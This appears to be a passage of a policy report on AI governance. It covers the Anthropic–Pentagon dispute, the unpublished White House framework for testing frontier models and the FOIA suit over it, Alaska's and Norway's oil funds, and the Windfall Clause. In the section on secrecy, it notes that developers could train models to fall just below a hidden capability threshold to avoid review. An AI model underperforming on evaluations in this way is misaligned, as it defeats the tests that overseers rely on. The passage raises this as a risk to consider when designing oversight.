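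Regardless of the contract, the public argument also benefited citizens by making Hegseth's insistence on "any lawful use" a rule they could know about and challenge, as second-order publicity requires. They still couldn't learn how the military was applying it.

### When a refusal can stop something

Anthropic's refusal kept its name off a contract it objected to, but it didn't deprive the Pentagon of AI. Suppose a government needs only one supplier and each of four companies has an even chance of refusing. If they decide independently, all four will refuse only

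0.5⁴ = 1 time in 16

so the government will nearly always find a seller. Having several suppliers may protect against secret loyalties, but it also makes it easier for the government to replace one that objects.

In April 2026, weeks after the designation, White House officials were discussing collaboration with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news reports indicated that the NSA had begun using it. Lin treated this as evidence that the government did not really regard the company as a saboteur. It also suggests that a large technical lead gives a company some bargaining power when it refuses a request. But the same lead could help the company's executives seize power themselves, so relying on it as a safeguard would be risky.

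Refusing can also be expensive. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if enforced in full, would eliminate between half and all of its defence-related revenue and cut its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. The company could afford to hold out partly because Lin suspended the measures within a month. Other suppliers will have noticed the cost, including those that would have lost in court or gone bankrupt before a ruling.

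Employees could make refusal more effective by acting together across companies. Staff at two of Anthropic's competitors, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief supporting it in the D.C. Circuit. If enough engineers at every leading company refused the same work, the government could not simply switch suppliers. The engineers' leverage would shrink as AI took over more of the research, since a company could then do the work without them.

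The government has other means of pressure. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks, while the White House was developing its own rules for testing AI before release.

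## The unpublished White House framework for testing AI models

President Trump asked for the framework in Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. In April, Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, and officials wanted to examine such models before they became widely available.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the director of the NSA decide which AI models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". Officials help choose these organisations, which get the model early partly so that they can strengthen the computer security of essential services. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026),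 a draft from May would have allowed the government 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14.

All of this is voluntary. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing AI. It also gives nobody a right to sue over how officials carry it out, so a company treated unfairly would need to rely on another law.

### Release by permission

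Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the version of Mythos that Anthropic sold to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable. Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and an online service can't easily check every user's nationality. This would explain why Americans lost access too. Stratfor reported that on 26 June the department let a small group of approved organisations use Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day.

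Anthropic said it had tested the model with government officials, who had assured it that the model was safe. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, noted that the government then justified the controls with verbal evidence, and that no expert-led evaluation had been reported. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, published by Transformer, raises the suspicion that officials were punishing Anthropic for the dispute that had led the Pentagon to label it a supply-chain risk. Officials may also have been alarmed by what the model could do. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

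OpenAI was more cautious. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" for customers who had expected an open launch, and the company said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

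In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. He had argued in August, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* for the Center for American Progress, that no single step amounted to licensing, but that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic, so its consent was voluntary only in name.

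A small calculation shows why such a threat can work without frequent use. Suppose a delay would cost a company $50 million and a forced withdrawal would cost it $500 million. The company will accept the delay if it thinks that refusing carries more than a

50 ÷ 500 = 10 per cent

chance of withdrawal. These figures are invented, but they show that officials could get their way after punishing only one company.

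Critics with very different politics agree with Conner, whose think tank is progressive. The Cato Institute called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise", and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June. However, the two main examples both predate the finished framework, so they are good evidence of what this administration will do to a developer but weaker evidence of what the framework requires.

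### Who has read the framework

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On 4 August officials went through the framework with several technology companies. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to publish it and would share the details only with companies that might take part. The AI Now Institute listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among them.

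*The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. This may be because the framework did not yet cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering including these models, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026). Developers of open models therefore had good reason to want to see the rules, but they had no chance to comment on them.

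On 9 September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked Trump to publish the framework. Rocco, in *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House*, put their number at 28. In their letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, the groups welcomed the effort to make AI safe but objected to a confidential process that gave the government priority access.

### The freedom-of-information suit

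Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that opposes authoritarianism, had already requested the framework's complete text and other records under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. It filed the request, *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists the defendants as the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices, one for science and technology policy and the other for cybersecurity. To withhold any of the records, the government has to show that one of the Act's nine exemptions applies.

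The science office soon released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost all of them blacked out. The pages did show that Michael Kratsios, who directs the office, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, were involved in the discussions.

On 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the identities of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the programme, and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. GOLD EAGLE, created under the same executive order, is a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate fixes for software flaws. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

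The refusal came on 30 October, in a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director on behalf of all four defendants. The office had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them, even in part. With the letter was a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes what was on it:

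- a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models";
- a seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May, with discussion of legal authority between the cyber office and government lawyers;
- 28 emails and letters to AI companies, totalling 46 pages, which identify the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model early.

Nothing on the list gives the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

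The dates of the emails support Conner's argument. The first is from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited release and five weeks before the framework was finished. Officials were therefore clearing customers before they settled the rules for doing so.

### The four exemptions

Exemption 1 protects properly classified information. The government claimed it for the framework and the emails, and wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That claim is hard to reconcile with the August report that the framework was not classified. An agency may classify a document after somebody has requested it, but a senior official must take part in the decision. Or perhaps only some passages are classified, in which case the government must release the rest unless it can't reasonably separate the two.

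Exemption 3 covers information that another law keeps confidential. The government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government. The Act could cover something a company submitted, but it applies less obviously to rules that officials wrote themselves. According to the Justice Department, courts have sometimes disagreed about which laws qualify.

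Exemption 4 protects confidential business information. The government applied it to the emails because officials had chosen the trusted partners from customer lists that AI companies gave them in confidence. Companies have a good reason to hide their customers from competitors, but the final list also shows who the government decided could use a powerful technology first.

Exemption 5 protects confidential advice within government, including legal advice and discussions that come before a decision. It fits the draft executive order well. The framework is harder to withhold because it is finished, and courts have long held that agencies can't use the protection for pre-decision discussions to hide rules they apply. The government also claimed a separate privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents. In 2013, however, a federal judge rejected such a claim for a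 foreign aid directive that the Obama administration had circulated widely among agencies. Officials have shown a draft of the AI framework to people outside the government.

If Protect Democracy contests the exemptions, a judge will decide afresh whether they apply. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in another case that courts read the exemptions narrowly and that the agency must justify withholding a record. In practice, judges give officials more leeway on national security, much as they do with the state secrets privilege. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

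### What secrecy protects

There are good reasons to keep some of this material secret. A hostile government that knew which hacking tasks the NSA uses could infer which attacks most worry the agency. Public tests would also soon lose their value, because their questions could end up in AI training data, letting a model score well from memory rather than skill.

An exact threshold could also help developers avoid review. If a model became "covered" when it completed 60 per cent of the tasks, a developer could train its model to complete only 59 per cent. Secrecy is only a partial defence, because the order lets officials share their assessments with developers. The companies best placed to game the tests may therefore know more about them than anyone else outside government.

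Companies also need confidence that the government will protect their secrets, because they are handing over unreleased products. An official who leaked one could damage the company and give criminals a powerful tool. Without confidentiality, a voluntary scheme would probably attract few companies.

### What secrecy hides

None of these reasons requires hiding how the government treats each company. A large developer that has read the framework can prepare its model, staff and launch date for the review. A smaller rival has to guess, and may not learn what officials want until it has spent most of its money. Investors may then prefer the larger company even if its model is no better. Just Security pointed out that companies often join voluntary schemes out of self-interest, and that this order could give both industry and the White House more power. The large developers reviewed a draft of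 the rules, so they may have had a chance to shape them.

Outsiders can't detect favouritism either. Suppose critics already suspect that officials favour company A over company B. Each company then submits three models, and officials clear all three of A's before any of B's. If the order were random, there would be 20 equally likely ways to divide the six places between the companies, so this result would happen by chance only

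1 time in 20.

That would be a reason to investigate, although the models from the company that waited longer might have been more dangerous. Outsiders can't make this comparison because the government doesn't publish how long it takes to clear each model.

In a more alarming example, Conner suggests that the administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner shortly before an election and refuse its Democratic counterpart. He offers no evidence that this has happened. Such an arrangement would be a mild form of the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. Officials could also quietly demand changes to a model's answers about politics before clearing it.

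Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the tests. In June the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department body that evaluates advanced AI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. Hsiao (2026) attributed this to the Wall Street Journal in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. Such reports let other researchers compare the government's results with their own and with a company's claims. Researchers can still test a model after its release, but they can't find out whether the government missed a danger or delayed a safe product because of a bad test.

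### What could be public

The framework is a shallow secret, because the public knows it exists. This is an improvement on the secrecy around the NSA's collection of phone records. Protect Democracy knew what to ask for and could sue within a month, without an insider having to break the law to reveal the framework.

Trump's published order explains the purpose of the reviews and which agencies run them, but not what a developer must do to get a model cleared or what happens if the developer refuses. Citizens would need to know those terms to judge the policy. The government could still argue that it also passes the test of second-order publicity, because the order is public and the framework is mere detail. The framework is only seven pages long and the order treats the classified tests separately, so most of the framework probably describes procedure.

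| Part of the programme | Danger in publishing it | What officials could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | None | The laws they rely on |
| Procedure | Very little | Who decides, how long it takes and how a developer can object |
| Decisions | Little once a model is on sale | Which models were covered and how long each review took |
| Trusted partners | Exposes customers and gives thieves a list of targets | How officials choose them, how many there are of each type, and the names later |
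| Tests and thresholds | Helps adversaries and lets developers game the results | The general abilities tested, and the findings of cleared outside reviewers |

The first three could be published now with little or no risk. Only the tests have a strong case for lasting secrecy, and they need cleared reviewers from outside the NSA as well as its own staff, because an agency can't easily see what its own test leaves out.

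California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, already handles secrets this way. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, release a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. They may redact trade secrets or passages that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the secret. They must also keep the full text for five years.

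The White House could follow the same rule for its seven-page framework. However, that framework is a stronger safeguard than California's SB 53 in another respect, because it lets officials examine the model itself. SB 53 makes companies explain themselves to the public, but they write their own safety standards and the state does not test models before release. A developer could therefore publish a poor plan, follow it faithfully and still release a dangerous model.

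Congress could require both. A House bill, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act*, would direct regulators to write rules on how developers disclose their testing, normally after the public has commented on a draft. Senator Mark Warner has proposed replacing voluntary access with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). That would give the government more power over developers than it claims under the current order, but elected representatives would have voted for it and everyone could read the law. Conner would let a president temporarily restrict a dangerous model if the government disclosed the restriction and the developer could challenge it in court. He would also consider letting Congress overrule the president. If those rules had applied in June, the government would have had to defend its evidence against Fable while the model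 was still off the market.

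## Alaska's oil dividend and Norway's oil fund

Publishing the rules for AI companies would do little for people who lose their wages to automation. The usual proposal for giving them an income is a public wealth fund, which holds shares, bonds and property and spends only part of the returns. Suppose a fund of 100 earns 7 in a year when prices rise by 3 per cent. It can keep 3 to offset inflation and pay out 4, and it can do the same every year without losing value.

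Alaska and Norway both built public investment funds from oil money. Alaska divides some of its fund's earnings equally among residents, while Norway spends its fund's earnings on public services. Both funds have grown enormously, but Alaska's politicians have stopped following the dividend formula in state law, and Norway's parliament has suspended the rules that let its fund exclude companies for unethical conduct.

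### How Alaska's fund works

In 1969 oil companies paid Alaska $900 million for the right to drill at Prudhoe Bay. The state spent the money within a few years, and many residents felt they had little to show for it. In November 1976 Alaskans voted by about two to one for a constitutional amendment that puts at least 25 per cent of the state's oil royalties, lease payments and similar mineral income into a permanent fund. A later law raised the share to 50 per cent for newer leases. Taxes on oil companies go to the ordinary budget.

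The amendment reserves the fund's principal for investment, so neither the governor nor the legislature may spend it. Releasing it would take another amendment, which needs two thirds of each house and a majority of voters. The profits go into a separate earnings reserve, which legislators can spend by a simple majority. According to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026), the fund has earned $114.5 billion since its first deposit in 1977, and the state has distributed $51.4 billion of this through dividends and services.

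Legislators also decide whether to move profits into the principal to protect it from inflation. Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026), an AI-written article, reports that the fund made $8.19 billion in the year to June 2026 and that none of it went into the principal, for the second year running. Keeping profits out of the principal doesn't break the amendment, but it leaves more of the fund that the legislature can spend.

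To receive a dividend, a person must have lived in Alaska for the whole of the previous calendar year and intend to stay. Children qualify, and their parents apply for them. People who spent the year in prison for a felony do not qualify. The first version of the scheme, passed in 1980, would have paid more to people who had lived in Alaska longer, but the US Supreme Court struck it down in 1982 because it treated newer residents as lesser citizens. The state paid the first dividend, of $1,000, that year, and each year's dividend has been the same for everyone eligible.

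### The formula and what people actually receive

State law still contains a formula for the dividend:

dividend = (0.21 × I × 0.5) ÷ N

I is the fund's total income over the last five financial years, excluding gains on investments it hasn't sold, and N is the number of people eligible. Twenty-one per cent of five years' income is slightly more than the average for one year, and the formula assigns half of that to dividends. Because the formula uses five years' income, a single bad year on the stock market has a limited effect.

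For the 2021 dividend, the five years' income came to roughly 3.2, 6.3, 3.3, 3.1 and 8.0 billion dollars, or $23.9 billion altogether. Half of 21 per cent of that is

$23.9 billion × 0.21 × 0.5 = $2.51 billion

Dividing this among about 640,000 people gives $3,900 each, before small deductions for running the programme. The state paid $1,114.

The gap remained wide in 2025. Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed dividends of about $3,900, but the legislature approved $1,000, which KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) calls the smallest in the state's history after inflation. The 2026 payment is $1,200, including $200 of "energy relief" (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026)). Nearly 600,000 people qualified, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026), a statement from the governor's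 office. If the fund had earned nothing at all in the previous four years, the formula would still have given each of them about

$8.19 billion × 0.21 × 0.5 ÷ 600,000 = $1,430

so the legislature paid less than one good year's income alone would have justified.

### Effects on work and poverty

A common objection to paying everyone is that people will stop working. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested this in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022). Every Alaskan gets the dividend, so they couldn't compare recipients with non-recipients in the same state. Instead, they compared Alaska up to 2014 with a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted average of other states whose employment had closely followed Alaska's before 1982.

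The dividend had no detectable effect on the share of people with jobs. Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, an increase of 17 per cent. Jones and Marinescu suggest that some people chose to work less, but that residents spent their dividends at local businesses, which then hired more staff. Alaska's economy rises and falls with the price of oil, which makes it hard to match with other states. And nobody could live on one or two thousand dollars a year, so the study provides little evidence about a payment large enough to replace wages.

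Small payments can still matter a great deal to poor households. In *Resource Rents, Universal Basic Income, and Poverty among Alaska's Indigenous Peoples* (2018), Matthew Berman used census records to work out how many people would fall below the official poverty line without their dividends. Census records don't include young children's income, so he added their payments. He estimated that dividends cut poverty among rural Indigenous Alaskans from 28 to 22 per cent. This method assumes recipients would have earned the same amount without the dividend, which is reasonable if Jones and Marinescu are right about employment.

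### How Alaska's promise weakened

The state followed its formula for more than thirty years. Then the price of oil collapsed in 2014, leaving the state with a deficit of several billion dollars. In June 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed $666 million of the roughly $1.36 billion that the legislature had set aside for dividends. Each resident received $1,022, about half the amount set by the formula.

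Senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the law required the state to transfer the dividend money automatically. The Alaska Supreme Court rejected that argument in August 2017, in *Wielechowski v. State*. Alaska's constitution forbids the state from committing revenue to a particular purpose in advance. The 1976 amendment made an exception for deposits into the fund, but the court found none for dividends. The legislature therefore has to approve the dividend money each year, and the governor can veto it.

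In 2018 the legislature passed a law limiting how much it would take from the fund each year. The limit is now 5 per cent of the fund's average value over five years, and the withdrawal provides more than 60 per cent of the state's unrestricted revenue, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (2026). But the law didn't set a split between dividends and public services, and it left the old formula in place.

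The two have competed ever since. The Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reported that the $1,000 dividend was expected to cost $685.3 million, compared with $1.4 billion for the education department and $1.1 billion for the health department. Paying 600,000 people $3,900 each would have cost $2.34 billion, nearly as much as both departments together.

Dunleavy had difficulty putting the dividend ahead of services. He won the governorship in 2018 after promising to pay full dividends and repay what the state had withheld. In 2019 he vetoed more than $400 million of other spending, including $130 million for the University of Alaska. Opponents began a campaign to remove him from office, and he restored some of the money.

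A cheaper government or higher taxes could also close the gap, but Alaska has no personal income tax and no statewide sales tax. Cutting the dividend has the same effect as taxing everyone the same amount. In 2025 a family of four received $11,600 less than Dunleavy had proposed, which is 29 per cent of a $40,000 income but 2.9 per cent of a $400,000 income. Keithley (2026), who campaigns for the dividend, makes this case in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response*. He points out that the richest fifth of American households average about $10,200 a year in interest, rent and other income from property, while the middle fifth average about $1,300. Rich Alaskans therefore have a reason to prefer a smaller dividend to an income tax, although this doesn't show that they caused the cuts.

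### Whether a universal payment creates its own defenders

Jay Hammond, the governor who introduced the dividend, hoped that people who received a yearly payment from the fund would stop politicians from squandering it. For a long time he seemed to be right. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's earnings for public services, and 83 per cent said no.

Voters still seem to influence the amount. The Juneau Empire noted in 2025 that, since 2020, legislators had approved larger dividends in election years. The payment rose from $1,114 in 2021 to $3,284 in 2022, from $1,312 in 2023 to $1,702 in 2024, and from $1,000 in 2025 to $1,200 in 2026. High oil prices explain much of the jump in 2022. But the pattern suggests politicians can satisfy the dividend's defenders by raising it before an election and cutting it afterwards, which they couldn't do if they followed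 the formula.

So people who receive universal payments do defend them, which has made the dividend very hard to abolish but not very hard to shrink. The legislature has never spent the fund's principal, because only voters can release it. Dunleavy proposed putting the dividend in the constitution too, but legislators did not agree. This would have stopped the legislature from cutting the dividend, but it would also have forced the state to cut school funding or raise taxes whenever its other income fell.

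Most Alaskans have jobs, so they could afford cuts to their dividend and could also threaten to leave the state. People in a fully automated economy who lived entirely on a dividend would have much more reason to defend it, but they could do so only by voting.

### Norway saves abroad and spends on services

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, commonly called the Oil Fund, received its first deposit in 1996 and receives all of the state's net income from oil and gas. It invests only abroad because spending so much money at home would push up prices and wages, which would hurt Norway's other exporters. Investing abroad also stops ministers from using the fund to help favoured Norwegian companies.

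Since 2001 Norwegian governments have followed a rule, which Jens Stoltenberg introduced as prime minister, to spend only the fund's expected return after inflation. They first put this at 4 per cent of the fund a year and lowered it to 3 per cent in 2017. They may spend more in a recession and less in a boom. The fund was worth about $2.1 trillion in late 2025, so 3 per cent would be $63 billion a year, or about $11,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. Parliament spends the money through the ordinary budget instead of paying it to individuals, and it covers about a quarter of government spending.

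This rule is only a guideline, so it is legally weaker than Alaska's dividend formula, but it has lasted. That is probably partly because Norwegians still pay high taxes, so the government doesn't have to choose between the fund and schools, and partly because there is no individual payment for politicians to raise before an election. The right-wing Progress Party opposed the rule in 2001 and campaigned against it for years, but accepted it when it entered government in 2013.

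Norway's parliament approves the most important decisions about the oil fund's risk and ethics, the finance ministry writes the detailed rules, and the central bank, Norges Bank, manages the investments. Ministers stay out of decisions about individual companies, according to the Norwegian government's *The Government Pension Fund 2025* (2025). About 97 per cent of the fund's value comes from the money the state paid in and the return on the market index the ministry tells the bank to follow, according to the government's *Executive summary*, so the bank's own choices have added very little.

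The government reports to parliament on the fund every year, and a parliamentary committee holds a hearing. Bache (2026), the governor of Norges Bank, told the committee in *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global* that war and protectionism now threatened the open trade behind the fund's growth. Parliament is therefore a forum in Bovens's sense, and it can also change the managers' instructions.

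### Public exclusions

In 2004 Norway created a Council on Ethics to examine the companies its oil fund invests in. The council has five members and a staff of nine. Until November 2025 it could recommend that Norges Bank sell a company's shares and exclude it from the fund, or place it under observation. The bank made the final decision, then the council and the bank published their reasons.

The rules covered products, such as tobacco and nuclear weapons, and conduct, including corruption, severe environmental damage and contributing to war crimes. The council's assessments had to be independent of financial and political considerations. The Council on Ethics' *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025* reports that the bank excluded 88 companies on the council's advice in those years. Some of the council's cases concerned companies whose surveillance technology had enabled serious abuses.

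The bank makes the final decision and doesn't always follow the council's advice to exclude a company. In seven cases during that period, the council recommended exclusion, but the bank put the company under observation instead. The public could still read the recommendation and see that the bank had chosen a milder response.

### Why parliament suspended the rules

In August 2025 the fund sold its shares in the American company Caterpillar because Israel had used the company's bulldozers in the Palestinian territories. The US government publicly expressed concern. The council also planned to look at Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company. A United Nations investigator had reported that these three companies gave Israel wide access to cloud computing and AI that improved its surveillance.

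The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund's ethics rules* (2025) reports that Stoltenberg, by now the finance minister, openly said he wanted to avoid a forced sale of the fund's shares in these companies. The seven largest American technology companies made up more than 15 per cent of the fund's shares. According to Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025), holdings worth as much as $230 billion were at risk.

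Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025) reported that parliament voted 85 to 17 on 4 November 2025 to change the rules. The governing Labour Party won with the votes of the centre-right opposition and against its usual allies on the left. Arild Hermstad, the leader of the Greens, said the change meant that "if you are a big enough company, you can do whatever you want".

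Three days later the finance ministry issued interim rules. The council still investigates companies, but it can only send Norges Bank a private assessment of the risk. The bank can't exclude a company or place it under observation, but it can talk to the company, vote at shareholder meetings and sell shares as part of its normal management (Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework*, 2025). Existing exclusions remained in place, and at the end of 2025 the fund excluded 115 companies on the council's advice (Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2025*).

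There are good arguments for the suspension. Stoltenberg said that a fund unable to own the world's largest companies could hardly remain a global index fund, IPE reported, and some Norwegian academics agreed that large and arbitrary exclusions would threaten a successful model. One can also argue that elected politicians, not a council of five experts, should decide something this important. But they decided in a hurry. ICAN Norge, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, objects in its timeline *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?* that parliament skipped its normal committee stage.

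### The committee's proposals

The government appointed a committee led by the former central bank governor Svein Gjedrem to write permanent rules. It reported on 15 October 2026. Under its proposals, the council would assess companies but no longer recommend what to do about them. Norges Bank would normally try to influence a company first and exclude it only if that failed, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). The proposals would also let the fund buy shares in companies that make nuclear weapons for Norway's allies.

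Two further changes are directly relevant to large technology companies. Norges Bank would have to consider whether excluding a company would stop the fund from being broad and diversified, and whether the company's home country might retaliate. Schjerva (2026), in *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?*, calls the first consideration "too big to exclude". He argues that the more powerful a company becomes, the harder it would be to use the fund's strongest sanction against it. He thinks the second would reward threats, because a government might protect its companies just by making Norges Bank believe it would retaliate.

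The committee faced a real problem, because retaliation could cost Norwegians far more than the company's shares were worth, and a responsible manager can't ignore that risk. But the old rules had kept such considerations out of the ethical assessment. In *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* (Tollersrud 2026), the Financial Times commentator Martin Sandbu warns that weakening the council will invite domestic and foreign interests to put more pressure on the authorities.

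These are still proposals. The government will consult the public before putting its own plan to parliament, and the interim rules apply until parliament decides. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reports fierce opposition from the Greens and the Socialist Left, whose votes Labour needs to pass its budget, though their objections are mostly about nuclear weapons.

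### Disciplining companies that pay for the welfare state

Norway's experience suggests that a public owner will discipline companies when it has relatively little money at stake. Norges Bank sold the fund's roughly $2 billion stake in Caterpillar despite the likely American reaction. But when $230 billion of shares was at risk, parliament changed the rules before the council had recommended excluding any of the large technology companies. Nobody knows whether the council would have done so, or whether the bank would have agreed.

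The $230 billion makes the cost of exclusion look larger than it is, because the fund would have received money for the shares and invested it elsewhere. The lasting cost would be any difference in returns. Suppose the excluded companies made up 15 per cent of the fund's shares and earned two percentage points a year more than whatever replaced them. The fund would lose

0.15 × 2 = 0.3 per cent

of the value of its shares each year. Shares are about 70 per cent of the fund, or $1.5 trillion, so this comes to about $4.5 billion, or 7 per cent of what the government can normally spend from the fund. That is a serious loss, but the welfare state could survive it. The fund would gain if the technology companies did worse than the rest of the market. Selling so many shares quickly might lower their price, though the fund could spread the sale over several years.

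American retaliation is harder to estimate and may have been the greater danger. A larger country would have less to fear from it. But a government that owned shares in the AI companies it regulated at home would face a different conflict of interest. Every rule that reduced the companies' profits would also reduce the government's income, and voters who received dividends might oppose the rule too.

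Owning shares doesn't give the fund much direct control either. On average it holds about 1.5 per cent of each listed company in the world, far too little to outvote other shareholders. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders also hold special shares with extra votes. The fund influences companies mainly through publicity, since being publicly excluded by the world's largest state investor can damage a company's reputation and encourage other investors to sell.

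The committee wants the bank to keep publishing the names of excluded companies and the reasons for excluding them, but Tollersrud reports that the council's advice to the bank would stay private. Norwegians would then not know when the bank had kept shares in a company despite a warning from the council. Publishing each assessment after the bank's decision would let them judge whether a company had stayed in the fund because it had done nothing seriously wrong or because it was too profitable to lose.

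## The Windfall Clause and OpenAI's profit cap

Norway's fund has to buy its technology shares at the market price. It might be cheaper for the public to ask AI companies to promise a share of their profits early, while enormous profits are still unlikely and the promise costs the companies almost nothing. It is difficult to hold a company to that promise once keeping it becomes expensive. OpenAI made a promise of this kind in 2019 with its profit cap, and researchers at Oxford University designed another, the Windfall Clause, in 2020.

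### How the Windfall Clause works

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed a contract that would bind an AI company to give away part of its profits if they became larger than any company's in history. OpenAI helped fund the research. A shorter version, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), defined a windfall as profits that a firm couldn't earn without a fundamental breakthrough in AI. The full report instead suggests a threshold of about 1 per cent of world output, which leaves much less room for legal dispute.

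Its illustrative schedule works like income tax bands:

| Yearly profit before tax, as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 per cent | 0 |
| 0.1 to 1 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 1 to 10 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Above 10 per cent | 50 per cent |

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. A company with a profit of $2.4 trillion, or 2 per cent of that, would give nothing from the first $120 billion, 1 per cent of the next $1.08 trillion and 20 per cent of the last $1.2 trillion:

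$10.8 billion + $240 billion = $250.8 billion

This is about a tenth of its profit. Each rate applies only within its band, so the company always keeps more by earning more.

No AI company is close to owing such sums. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), so the company would owe nothing even if every dollar were profit. The 1 per cent band is partly meant to start small payments early. These would give everyone practice, and a company that had already paid would find it harder to argue in court that it never meant to be bound.

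The schedule would raise far more from one giant company than from several large ones with the same total profits. Suppose AI profits reached 18 per cent of world output. A single company earning all those profits would owe about $7 trillion a year. Twenty companies each earning 0.9 per cent of world output would owe about $190 billion between them, less than 1 per cent of their profits, even though just as many people might have lost their jobs.

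### Why a company might sign

O'Keefe and colleagues expect a company that signs the clause to gain goodwill from customers and to find it easier to hire researchers who care about the effects of their work. Signing might also protect the company politically. If AI put most people out of work, governments would be under great pressure to tax or seize the companies responsible, but they might be more lenient with one that had already promised to share its profits.

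The promise also costs a company little when it signs. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1 per cent chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060. They discount future costs by 10 per cent a year and get a present cost of $649 million, about 60 per cent more than the most generous American corporation gave in 2015. They argue that American company law would allow directors to make the promise, because courts judge them by what they could expect when they signed.

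But the cost doesn't stay low. If the same company later had an even chance of reaching those profits in five years, the same method would give

0.5 × $488 billion × 0.9⁵ ÷ 0.1 = $1.4 trillion

which is more than two thousand times as much. O'Keefe and colleagues call their project time-sensitive because companies will be less willing to sign once they see a windfall coming. Companies that had already signed would have just as strong a reason to get out.

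Some ways of avoiding payment are fairly easy to block. The contract can cover a company's subsidiaries, so that it can't hide profits in them. If the company sold its AI to another that hadn't signed, the sale price would count as profit. It couldn't lawfully pay everything to shareholders first, because it would have to allow for its debts, including what it owed under the contract.

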